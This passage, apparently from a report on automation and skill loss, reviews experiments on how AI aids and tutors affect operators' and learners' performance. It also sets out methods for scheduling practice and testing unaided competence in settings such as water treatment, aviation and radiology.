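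In another experiment in the collection, 24 people worked by hand for ten minutes, then with one of their three tasks automated for ten minutes, then by hand again for ten minutes. Automating one task improved their performance on the other two by 0.27 to 0.49 standard deviations, and their manual performance afterwards was no worse than before. Ten minutes is far too short for much skill to fade, so this result mainly shows that the handover did little harm.

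Frequent handovers may be more disruptive. In a further experiment, either the person or the computer switched the steering task between manual and automatic control. In preliminary results, performance was worse with more switches, but it dropped less when people controlled the switching. A plant should therefore return a task to the operator at predictable times and let the operator postpone it when something else needs attention.

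Designers can also leave people one step of the task instead of returning all of it. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots steered a simulated aircraft, monitored its systems and dealt with targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found each target, identified it and fired. In another, the computer did everything except fire, and the pilot had to check the target and the weapon before firing. Pilots steered more accurately with either kind of automation than without it, but they responded faster to problems with the aircraft's systems when they had to fire the weapon themselves.

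Pilots monitored faster when they had more to do. Hancock had expected that being responsible for an action they could not control would increase their mental workload. With full automation they still had to watch the targets, and Hancock told them he would ask how many the system had destroyed correctly. A pilot who only confirms targets gets little practice at finding them, and Hancock did not test whether people who keep only the last step retain the skills needed for the earlier ones.

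### Suggesting a route or letting pilots draw it

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared three aids for changing an aircraft's route in bad weather. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each used one of them:

- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
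- **Suggestions on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestions.** The pilot had both of these tools, and the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

In the third of the four test flights, the program suggested a poor route between two severe thunderstorms because it treated the weather forecast as certain. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made each choice.

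| Choice | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1: flew the route the computer favoured, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight 2: went north, the more efficient way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Flight 3: flew the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Flight 3: examined more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Good suggestions clearly helped. On the second flight, the pilots who drew a route to the south used about 3 per cent more fuel and arrived about eight minutes later than they would have by going north. Three pilots in the sketching group had not looked at the available wind information. On the third flight, one pilot sketched a detour that used 24 per cent more fuel than a more reasonable route, and two others made six attempts each before settling on one.

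Poor suggestions seem to have done harm, but the evidence for this is weaker, because with only ten pilots in each group, a difference between four and one could easily be due to chance. The pilots' comments as they worked give a better idea of how a suggestion could mislead them. On the third flight, nine of the ten with automatic suggestions examined alternatives to the computer's route. But several rejected the better western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, then returned to the computer's route without examining its risks.

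Sketching a route made pilots notice details that reviewing a suggested one did not. On the first flight, pilots who sketched had to zoom in to choose each leg, which let them see how close one leg came to the forecast storm. Many chose a wider detour in case the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who were given a suggested route looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine.

The sketching aid did the arithmetic but left pilots to plan the route themselves, so it probably gives more planning practice than the other two. Layton and colleagues tested how pilots planned with each aid, but not how well they planned without it afterwards. Sketching also did not always prevent poor choices. One pilot who used it chose each leg separately, never compared whole routes, and ended up on the same poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer.

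### Criticising the user's answer

A critiquing system lets the user produce a partial or complete answer and then comments on it. In principle this combines the advantages of sketching and suggestions, because the user does the thinking first and the program then catches mistakes, such as forgetting to check the wind. The program can do this even if it can't solve the whole problem.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested such a critic with medical technologists, who identify antibodies in a patient's blood. Across four cases, the group with the critic made fewer misdiagnoses than a group working without help, a difference so large that it would arise by chance less than five times in a million. The critic's users also tended to do better in the case that went beyond its competence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

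That last result is encouraging, because poor advice seemed to do harm in the flight-planning experiment. But the comparison group had no aid, so the test cannot show that a critic is better than a recommender. Layton and colleagues compared sketching with recommendations but did not test a critic. The technologists also solved only four cases, so we cannot tell whether years of relying on the system to catch their mistakes would make them careless.

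A critic can also mislead when it raises no objection, because the user may take this as approval even if the critic has no rule about the error in question. The designer can reduce this risk by having the critic list what it has checked. At the water-treatment works, it might report that it has checked the dose and the sensor's signal but has no information about the pump's condition.

### Making people think about an AI system's answer

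*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people on three designs meant to get users to think before accepting an AI's advice. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance (accepting the AI's advice even when it is wrong) compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

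Deciding first does not necessarily teach people anything. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, ran three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with simulated AI advice:

1. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing made better decisions than people without help, but they did not learn.
2. People who chose first and then saw the recommendation and explanation also made better decisions, and again did not learn.
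3. People who saw only an explanation, and had to work out the answer from it, made better decisions and did learn.

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people in the third experiment had to think harder about the explanation because they could not choose without using it. Employers may help people resist bad advice by asking for their judgement first, but they may teach them more by leaving out the recommendation.

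An aid can also teach while giving a recommendation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had the AI predict what a person would choose, then explain why its own choice was different. At the water-treatment works, an ordinary explanation might be "Raise the dose, because organic matter is high." A contrastive one would add, "The water looks clear, so you may expect to lower the dose, but dissolved organic matter is using up the chlorine."

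In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved participants' ability to make decisions independently, compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice, without reducing their accuracy while using the AI. This makes the design attractive for qualified operators, who need both good results during the shift and lasting skill. However, it depends on correctly predicting the user's mistake, and experienced operators may soon ignore explanations that correct errors they would never make.

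Xu and colleagues' results with a newer AI system are a reason for caution, because its explanations did not reliably help people when it was wrong. People may find a fluent explanation of a wrong answer as convincing as an explanation of a correct answer.

These experiments mostly involved volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks for a short time. Qualified operators can compare the AI's answer with what they already know, which could help them notice errors, but they also have less to learn from an explanation. The results are therefore better evidence of which designs make people think than of how much skill an operator would keep after five years.

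### The price of making people think

Designs that make users think take longer to use. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans a month and gets 20 wrong. Asking the radiologist to record a judgement first adds 30 seconds to each scan, or a little over eight hours a month. If this raises the share of errors the radiologist catches from 30 to 50 per cent, the radiologist catches four more errors a month, with about two hours of extra work for each.

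The hospital may be able to catch more errors per hour by asking for a prior judgement only on poor-quality scans. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors occur among 200 such scans. Asking for a prior judgement on those takes 1 hour 40 minutes and catches 2.4 more errors on average, or one for every 42 minutes. The hospital could add a random selection of the other scans so that radiologists keep practising on ordinary cases.

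In an emergency, even 30 seconds may be too long, and having a second answer to check can make performance worse, as in the Ephrath study that Bainbridge cited. A designer could require operators to judge routine cases themselves before seeing the aid's answer, which would give them practice, and have the aid answer immediately when time is short.

Users may also reject the aid. Andes and Rouse write that most aiding systems had been unsuccessful because organisations either never put them into service or did so and found that people did not use them. They cite earlier work by Klein for this and give no count of their own. They blame rigid designs of the kind Bainbridge criticised. They also warn that an aid may have to perform much better than its users before people will accept it, because users tend to overrate their own performance.

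However, an aid's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. The pilots in the flight-planning experiment liked the system, and one said, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." Yet some of them had just chosen a dangerous route with its help. An employer testing an aid should therefore measure how long people take and how well they do when its advice is right, when its advice is wrong, and some weeks later with the aid off. To test how people handle wrong advice, the employer has to plant some, which it should do only in a simulator or on past cases.

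Designs from more than one designer are worth testing. Andes and Rouse asked designers to specify what help a fighter pilot should get during a simulated mission of 42 events. Each designer was consistent across events, but the designers differed substantially in the help they chose and the information they used to choose it.

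## Learning the job with the aid switched on

Qualified operators usually learned the job before they had an aid. New recruits may have the aid from their first day, so they risk never acquiring the skills themselves, which is called never-skilling. Their employer has to decide how much help the aid should give while they learn.

### The assistance dilemma

A trainee at the water-treatment works who gets no help may spend an hour in the wrong menus and learn nothing, but one who gets the answer immediately will restore the chlorine dose without having practised finding the fault. Researchers who study tutoring use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding how much help to give.

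Suppose a trainee has ten hours for practice problems, and each problem takes 30 minutes alone, 15 minutes with hints or 10 minutes with the full answer. The trainee can then get through 20, 40 or 60 problems. Hints are better than working alone if each hinted problem teaches more than half as much as one solved alone. For full answers, the threshold is a third.

A supervisor cannot judge these proportions by watching, because trainees who have the answers finish more problems and look more capable. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates performance, which is how well people do during practice, from learning, which is what they retain after a delay and a change of conditions. Practice that feels harder often produces more lasting learning, a pattern psychologists call desirable difficulties.

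But novices can also get too little help. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students. Those who received specific directions on their work had about three times the odds of revising it compared with those who received only prompts to reflect. Novices often did not know how to act on the prompts. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system.

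### Practice with the autopilot on

The experiment closest to an operator's job is in Blitch's *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training* (2012). Twenty students with no flying experience learned to fly a simulated Predator, a US military drone. They practised slowing down, turning and descending, with 20 one-minute attempts at each, and then tried to land five times.

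Half of them flew entirely by hand. The other half also landed by hand, but during the turns an autopilot controlled the throttle and the pitch of the nose, so they controlled only the bank angle.

Trainees who had used the autopilot strayed further from the correct descent path, with an average error score of 186 compared with 124 for the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they followed the route over the ground. This pattern makes sense because the autopilot had handled the throttle and pitch, which pilots use to control their descent. By the fifth landing the scores were 132 and 111, a difference that could be due to chance. The lost practice may therefore have only delayed the skill, although nobody in either group ever landed to the simulator's standard.

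The groups may also have been unequal from the start. In the first exercise, before anyone had used the autopilot, the trainees who would later get it met the simulator's standard an average of 1.3 times out of 20, compared with 5.7 for the others. With ten people in each group, this difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it could explain some of the gap in the landings.

Blitch followed up research by Clegg and colleagues, whose trainees ran a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. Automation helped the trainees at first, but the advantage disappeared as they gained experience. When the researchers removed the automation for the final test, performance fell among the trainees for whom it had switched on by itself.

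### Answers or hints

A chatbot can give a learner anything from a small hint to the complete answer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a chatbot in a study of nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam on similar problems without any help.

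The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT, based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a guarded version of the same chatbot, which was told to give hints but not the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

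| Help during practice | Estimated practice score | Estimated exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The guarded version avoided this harm, but it made almost no difference to exam scores even though it more than doubled practice scores.

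An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examined whether students had learned the plain chatbot's mistakes. When asked repeatedly for the answers, the chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time. But its error rate on a practice problem had little effect on how its users did on the matching exam problem. The researchers concluded that the main cause was students using the chatbot as a "crutch". The guarded version had both the correct solutions and an instruction to give hints, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

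Students who used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the guarded version wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. An employer should therefore not rely on trainees to report that an aid is hindering their learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among working programmers. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to write two features using Trio, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz without AI.

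The AI company Anthropic reported that programmers in its study who had an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67 per cent. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for checking an AI system's work. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which the researchers think taught them how to debug.

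The researchers then used screen recordings to group the assistant's users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| They asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| They relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
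| They asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| They asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The seven programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took no longer. However, the groups were tiny, and because people chose how to work, the better programmers may have been the ones who asked about concepts. The quiz also came right after the task, so it doesn't measure what anyone would remember a month later.

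Fan reports a similar division in trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people. Having an AI assistant lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, and the drop was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for solutions instead of hints.

### Getting learners to ask for less

If asking for answers is the problem, a designer could penalize requests for help more heavily. Wu, Belem and Fu, who used logic puzzles to show that scores with AI overstate later ability, also tested this. In each puzzle, people put six objects in order using five clues, and each request for help revealed one object's position. People earned one point for each correct puzzle. During the 20 minutes when help was available, some lost 0.1 points per request and others lost 0.18.

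Wu and colleagues recorded an average of 6.67 requests for help at the low price and 3.33 at the high price, although this difference met only a lenient statistical standard. After help was removed, all the groups were equally accurate, but the low-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the high-price group and 92 for people who had never had help.

After allowing for initial ability, the number of requests for help did not predict how much people improved. The time they spent working alone before asking was a better predictor. An extra minute alone, out of 20, was associated with 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers in the final test. People chose how long to keep trying, so the correlation may not be causal. Still, it suggests that a log of trainees' requests should include how long they worked on the problem before asking.

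In a study by Maier and colleagues, giving fewer points for correct answers when an AI assistant had supplied all or part of the solution did not work. The study had 704 adults practise ten fraction problems and then answer six more without help. During practice, most could use an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only if explicitly asked. In some groups, a correct answer earned ten points if the person had worked alone or with guidance, five if the assistant had supplied an intermediate result, and one if it had supplied the full answer.

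Other groups received short written feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. The researchers call this metacognitive feedback because it is meant to help people think about their own thinking.

| Practice condition | Problems on which people requested the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
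|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not available | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with reduced points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half. It seems to have worked mainly by breaking a habit. After requesting one full answer, people without feedback requested the next one 70 per cent of the time, while those with feedback did so 56 per cent of the time. Reducing the points made people use the assistant less overall but did not significantly change their requests for full answers or their test scores.

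The evidence that feedback improved test scores is fairly weak. The effect was significant on the planned one-sided test, but the 95 per cent confidence interval narrowly includes zero. People who got feedback also did about as well as people who had practised without AI, so feedback may have prevented a loss without adding anything. The test came immediately after practice.

The assistant without feedback did no significant harm either, unlike the plain chatbot in Turkey. Maier and colleagues think this may be because people had to ask explicitly for the full answer, and fewer than 40 per cent of the assistant-only group ever did. A designer could easily copy this by having an aid start with guidance and show the answer only when the user presses a separate button.

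### When help improves later unaided work

Some trials have found that learners do better on their own after using AI. Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. They report in a July 2026 version of their paper that access to AI raised scores on an immediate unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Some of the gain remained a week later. It lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them.

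Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. This may explain why they did better while the programmers did worse. The students' test covered the topic, which they had more time to learn because the AI did some of the writing. The programmers were quizzed on coding and debugging, which the AI had taken over.

Help can also benefit learners who would otherwise stay stuck. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who got mathematics hints written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who got no help.

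Learners may gain even more if they do the whole task and the AI comments on it. Fan cites a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI system evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures.

Gains in ordinary schools have been smaller. *One Click Away* covers a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students used Khan Academy's online exercises with an AI tutor set to coach them instead of giving answers. Their mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The students received the exercises and the tutor together, so the tutor may account for only part of the gain.

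These results suggest that designers should leave learners the step they will later have to do alone and automate other work that gets in the way. A trainee at the water-treatment works who must be able to set the chlorine target unaided should practise setting it. The AI system could meanwhile find past records, convert units and comment on the trainee's choice.

Fan considers this explanation strong but unproven. Researchers have randomly assigned different kinds of help, but nobody has randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did. The kind of help doesn't determine this, because a learner can click through hints without thinking or check a full answer carefully.

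Effort probably doesn't fully explain how much people learn from practice. In an experiment on writing cover letters, people who practised with an AI tool improved more on a test the next day than people who practised without it, even though they put in less effort. A good example can teach learners something they might never discover alone, so a course can reasonably begin with some complete answers.

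Most of these experiments were too short to detect slow effects. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an observational study of 26,000 students. Six months after students first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20 per cent. The full effect on entrance exams, a fall of 18 to 24 per cent, took about two years to appear. The students self-reported when they had started using AI, and those who started early may have differed in other ways. But an employer that tests trainees only at the end of a short course could miss a similar decline.

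### A tutor that becomes an assistant

Operators usually get their tutor and their aid from different suppliers, so nobody plans the move from one to the other. Around 1990, Chu, Mitchell and Jones at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on a single system for both. In their tutor/aid paradigm, software teaches a novice operator and then becomes the operator's assistant as their skill grows. Chu and Mitchell (1992) explain in *A pedagogical design and architecture for intelligent tutoring and aiding* that the tutor should also prepare the operator to use it as an assistant after training.

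They expected a single system to cost less over time than two, and thought operators would be more motivated to learn, use and trust it. Operators might also better understand the assistant's limits from seeing it at work during training. These expectations were reasons for building the system and still needed testing.

The prototype tutor, GT-VITA, taught people to control satellites from the ground at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. It ran on top of a real-time simulation of the control centre and showed the equipment as animated diagrams, because existing operators lacked a broad view of the whole system. Training had three phases:

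1. **Declarative.** The student learned what the parts were, such as the spacecraft's subsystems and the computers on the ground, and then how data flowed between them. This is mostly system knowledge.
2. **Procedural.** The tutor demonstrated each control activity and then told the student how to carry it out. This is operational knowledge.
3. **Practice.** The student applied both kinds of knowledge in the simulation. In one type of practice lesson, the tutor intervened only at critical points.

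Students received less help as they progressed. A companion project, GT-MOCA, was building the assistant for live work and used many of the same diagrams. A trainee who moved from one to the other would already know where to look for a fault.

In June 1991, sixteen NASA staff volunteered to try GT-VITA for six to nine hours each. They included software testers, administrators, spacecraft specialists and computer operators, but none had worked as an operator in the control centre. All completed the seven kinds of lesson and agreed that GT-VITA would be useful for training novices. Some NASA staff thought it could save several months of training, and Goddard began putting it into use.

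The volunteers had different backgrounds but performed about equally well in the practice lessons and made the same errors. The developers credited the tutor's flexibility and adaptability. However, the shared errors could also mean that the tutor had explained something badly, in which case it would have taught every new operator the same mistake.

The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether GT-VITA taught people better than Goddard's usual mix of classes, manuals and learning on the job. The volunteers were not training for the job, and the trial did not follow them into live work. GT-VITA also could not yet move a student between lessons automatically as their skill changed.

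Most importantly, the developers had not built the change from tutor to aid. The trial therefore did not test the central idea, including whether operators who keep the assistant could still work without it. A fair test would compare three groups of recruits: one with a tutor that gradually becomes an assistant, one with a tutor followed by a separate aid, and one with the aid from the first day. Each group would then handle new faults with and without the aid.

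A newer proposal for medical training raises the same problem. Tsim and colleagues distinguish help from a human expert, which fades as the learner becomes independent, from help from AI, which stays while the learner gets better at directing it. They conjecture that doctors need both kinds of development. If an assistant is never withdrawn, something else must ensure that the learner can work alone, and the tutor/aid design does not do this by itself.

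### When to withdraw help and when to restore it

According to Blitch, Clegg and colleagues gradually lowered the level of automation during training in their second experiment with the juice plant, but performance still dropped when they removed it. Switching tasks at random between the person and the machine did not solve the problem either. A trainer should therefore withdraw help when trainees show that they can do without it, not on fixed dates.

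Showing this requires short tests with the aid off, on cases the trainee has not seen before. Between tests, the trainer can record how long the trainee works before asking for help and what kind they ask for.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that such records can be useful. They analysed results for 770 students from ten Taipei high schools who took a five-month Python course. All had an AI tutor that held back answers until they had made a serious effort. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, software estimated each student's mastery and chose the next problem from four levels of difficulty.

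Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. The software based its estimates partly on the number of serious attempts at each problem and the quality of the student's conversation with the tutor. Checking only whether the first answer was right would have been of little use, because beginners nearly always make a typing or syntax mistake in their first attempt at a program. The trial varied the difficulty of the problems, not the amount of help, so using the same kind of estimate to gradually reduce help is reasonable but still needs testing.

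The trainer also has to decide how many successes are enough. If the standard is four correct out of five, a trainee who can handle only half of such cases will pass 19 per cent of the time. Requiring nine out of ten reduces this to about 1 per cent, but a trainee who can handle 95 per cent of cases will fail about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent under the easier standard. The easier standard is good enough when the next stage still includes help, because the trainer can easily correct a mistake. The stricter one makes more sense before the trainee works alone.

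At the water-treatment works, the stages for learning to set the chlorine target might look like this.

| Stage | What the AI system does | When the trainee moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Shows the target and the reasons for it | Predicts four of five new targets before seeing them |
| Hints | Answers questions but does not give the target | Sets four of five targets correctly without hints |
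| Comments | Responds only after the trainee has set the target | Sets nine of ten correctly with the system off |
| Supervised shifts | Stays silent unless the dose is about to become unsafe | Satisfies an assessor, including on a case where the system's advice is wrong |
| Qualified work | Gives recommendations as normal | Not applicable |

The trainer should gradually withdraw help, separately for each skill. A trainee may be ready to test water samples alone but still need hints when the test result doesn't match the reading on the screen. The trainer can keep providing help throughout for tasks that operators will never have to do unaided.

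Performance often dips when help is removed, so one bad result doesn't justify bringing it back. The drone trainees' descent errors fell over five landings without any help. A simple rule would be to return to the previous stage after two failures in a row on similar cases. A trainee who can handle 95 per cent of cases has a 0.25 per cent chance of failing any given two in a row, while one who can handle half has a 25 per cent chance.

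Help should come back sooner in two situations. On live equipment, the system or a supervisor should step in before a mistake becomes dangerous. In a simulator, a trainee who has stopped making progress, for example by repeating the same failed action for 20 minutes, should get the smallest hint that lets them continue. A trainee who tries a new measurement each time may still be getting useful practice.

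After restoring help, the trainer should test the trainee again on a different case with the aid off. Otherwise a trainee who was stuck for one afternoon could keep getting hints for the rest of the course, and the records would show only that their scores had improved.

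## Scheduling practice and testing competence

Trainees who qualify by working without the aid may go back to using it on every shift, and the skill they showed will begin to fade. Their employer has to decide how to maintain that skill, how often to refresh it and how to test it. US regulators have answered some of these questions for airlines and nuclear plants, but the European Union's AI rules leave most of them to the employer.

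### Four ways to keep a skill in use

| Method | Suits | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work during normal operation | Hand control and a feel for the process | Less efficient running | A mistake affects the live process |
| Simulator sessions | Serious faults and full takeovers | Equipment, instructors and time away from work | People learn the exercises instead of the skill |
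| Short spaced refreshers | Procedures and some diagnosis | A few minutes of a shift, and someone to write new problems | People can describe actions they can no longer carry out |
| Planned periods without the aid | Judgement on ordinary cases | Slower work, and errors the aid would have prevented | Managers choose quiet periods, so hard cases go unpractised |

Airline pilots now get little manual practice at work. They usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA safety alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and possibly whole flights. The captain decides each time, taking into account weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience. Practising on ordinary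 flights carries some risk, so the ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training, recommended that each airline formally assess that risk and base its policy on the result.

Which skills pilots practise also depends on which systems they switch off. With the autopilot off but the flight director on, a display still shows them how to steer, so they practise moving the controls but do less of the thinking. Without the flight director, they have to work out the path from their instruments. The FAA recommends practising with several combinations of systems on and off. The harder combinations are probably more valuable, since automation seems to weaken pilots' thinking more than their handling.

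Some operators can easily get less manual practice than others. Long flights carry extra pilots, and the FAA wants airlines to make sure each of them regularly gets time at the controls. A plant that did all its manual work on the day shift would leave its night operators without practice.

Full practice on rare faults needs a simulator, but short refreshers are much cheaper. An operator might spend the first ten minutes of a shift diagnosing a fault from a picture of the control panel. Bainbridge thought simple pictures were adequate for faults that steady readings reveal, provided the operator has time to wait for the readings to settle. Faults that appear as a change over time need a moving simulation. She added that practice at recognising faults does not teach people to deal with unknown ones or choose the right action, so these refreshers cannot replace full exercises.

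Operators are less accurate when they practise without the aid. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss a problem in 2 per cent of scans with an AI system's help and in 3 per cent without it. If they read 50 of each month's 1,000 scans unaided, they can expect to miss one more problem every two months. The hospital could catch some of these by running the AI system after the radiologist has recorded a finding. A later check can't undo a wrong dose in a town's water supply, so operators practising there need a supervisor or a limit on how much they can change the dose.

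### Setting the interval

To set an interval, an employer needs the success rate just after practice, the rate after a known period without practice, and the lowest rate it will accept. Suppose operators at the invented water-treatment works handle 95 per cent of simulated takeovers successfully straight after a session and 60 per cent a year later, and the works requires 80 per cent. If the rate falls by the same proportion every month (exponential decay), the success rate after *t* months is

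*P*(*t*) = 0.95 × e^(−*kt*), where *k* = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.60) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.038.

It reaches the standard when

*t* = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.80) ÷ *k* ≈ 4.5 months.

An annual session would therefore leave operators below standard for about seven and a half months each year. The table compares other intervals, assuming each session brings operators back to 95 per cent.

| Time between sessions | Success rate just before the next session | Average success rate | Months a year below standard |
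|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 60% | 76% | 7.5 |
| 6 months | 75% | 85% | 3 |
| 4 months | 82% | 88% | 0 |
| 3 months | 85% | 90% | 0 |

More frequent sessions need not take more time in total. Four two-hour sessions take as long as one eight-hour session, although the employer has to arrange cover four times. This schedule works only if two hours is enough to restore the skill, which the employer can check by testing operators at the end of a two-hour session.

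The shape of the curve makes little difference. If the success rate fell in a straight line from 95 to 60 per cent, it would reach 80 per cent after 5.1 months instead of 4.5. The standard matters far more. Requiring 90 per cent would shorten the interval to about six weeks, while accepting 70 per cent would lengthen it to eight months. The employer should therefore base the standard on the harm a failed takeover could do, before considering the cost of the resulting schedule.

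An average also hides the people who lose the skill fastest. Someone whose success rate falls twice as quickly as average reaches 80 per cent in a little over two months. If an operator works alone at night, the interval has to suit that operator.

The works can collect its own figures by testing some operators three months after training, others after six and others after twelve. It should test different people each time, because a test is also practice, and retesting the same people would make the skill appear to last longer than it does. It should count only first attempts, and measure diagnosis separately from hand control.

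### How spaced practice slows forgetting

The calculation so far assumes that people forget equally fast after every session. But people usually retain a skill longer if they spread their practice out than if they do the same amount all at once. Psychologists call this the spacing effect.

US Air Force researchers developed the Predictive Performance Equation to estimate how a particular history of practice will affect later performance. It first calculates the strength of a memory or skill, *M*:

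*M* = *N*^*c* × *T*^(−*d*)

*N* is the number of practice sessions and *c* is the rate of learning. *T* is the average time since those sessions, weighted so that recent ones count more. The weight of a session *t* days ago is proportional to *t*^(−*x*), and researchers usually set *x* to 0.6 and *c* to 0.1. The rate of forgetting, *d*, depends on the gaps between sessions:

*d* = *b* + *m* × the average of 1 ÷ ln(gap + e)

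Here e is about 2.718, and *b* and *m* are numbers fitted to people's results. A longer gap makes the fraction smaller, so the skill fades more slowly afterwards. A final formula converts strength into the chance of success:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((*τ* − *M*) ÷ *s*))

The chance is 50 per cent when *M* equals the threshold *τ*, and *s* controls how sharply it changes around that point.

Suppose one group of operators has four sessions on consecutive days and another has four sessions 30 days apart. With time in days and invented values of *b* = 0.04, *m* = 0.08, *τ* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.1, the equation gives these results.

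| | Sessions a day apart | Sessions 30 days apart |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of forgetting, *d* | 0.101 | 0.063 |
| Success one day after the last session | 99% | 98% |
| Success 180 days after the last session | 69% | 90% |

A trainer who tested both groups the next day would see almost no difference and might choose the four-day course because it is easier to arrange. Six months later, the operators who took it would be well below the 80 per cent standard.

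Walsh, Gluck and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms Underlying the Spacing Effect in Learning*, tested the Predictive Performance Equation against two other models. Participants learned pairs of Japanese and English words, with repetitions bunched together or spaced out. They took a test 1 to 21 days later that gave them the right answers as they went, so they could relearn what they had forgotten. In two experiments, spacing slowed the initial learning, but people remembered more at the start of the later test and relearned the rest faster. Only the Predictive Performance Equation was consistent with the faster relearning. If the same holds for operators, those who have spaced their practice may also need shorter refreshers.

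Learning word pairs is very different from taking over a plant, and three weeks is much shorter than the gaps employers have to plan for. In the invented example, the equation predicts that the operators with spaced sessions would stay above 80 per cent for nearly three years. No employer should rely on that without testing it. A safer way to use the model is to start with short gaps and lengthen them, for example to one month, then two, then four, as long as people still succeed at the first attempt. Anyone who fails goes back to the previous gap.

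### Testing people without the aid

An employer can test unaided performance only with the aid off, so most of the records it already has are unsuitable. In the earlier comparison of training and aiding, training made a difference only when the aid failed. If that were true of a real plant, its operators could lose all the benefit of their training without any change in the records from normal shifts.

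Switching the aid off is not enough if people know what is coming. The FAA points out that many exercises that pilots must fly by hand, such as an approach with one engine out, are familiar and repetitive, and "may not measure the true underlying skill level". It suggests adding unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

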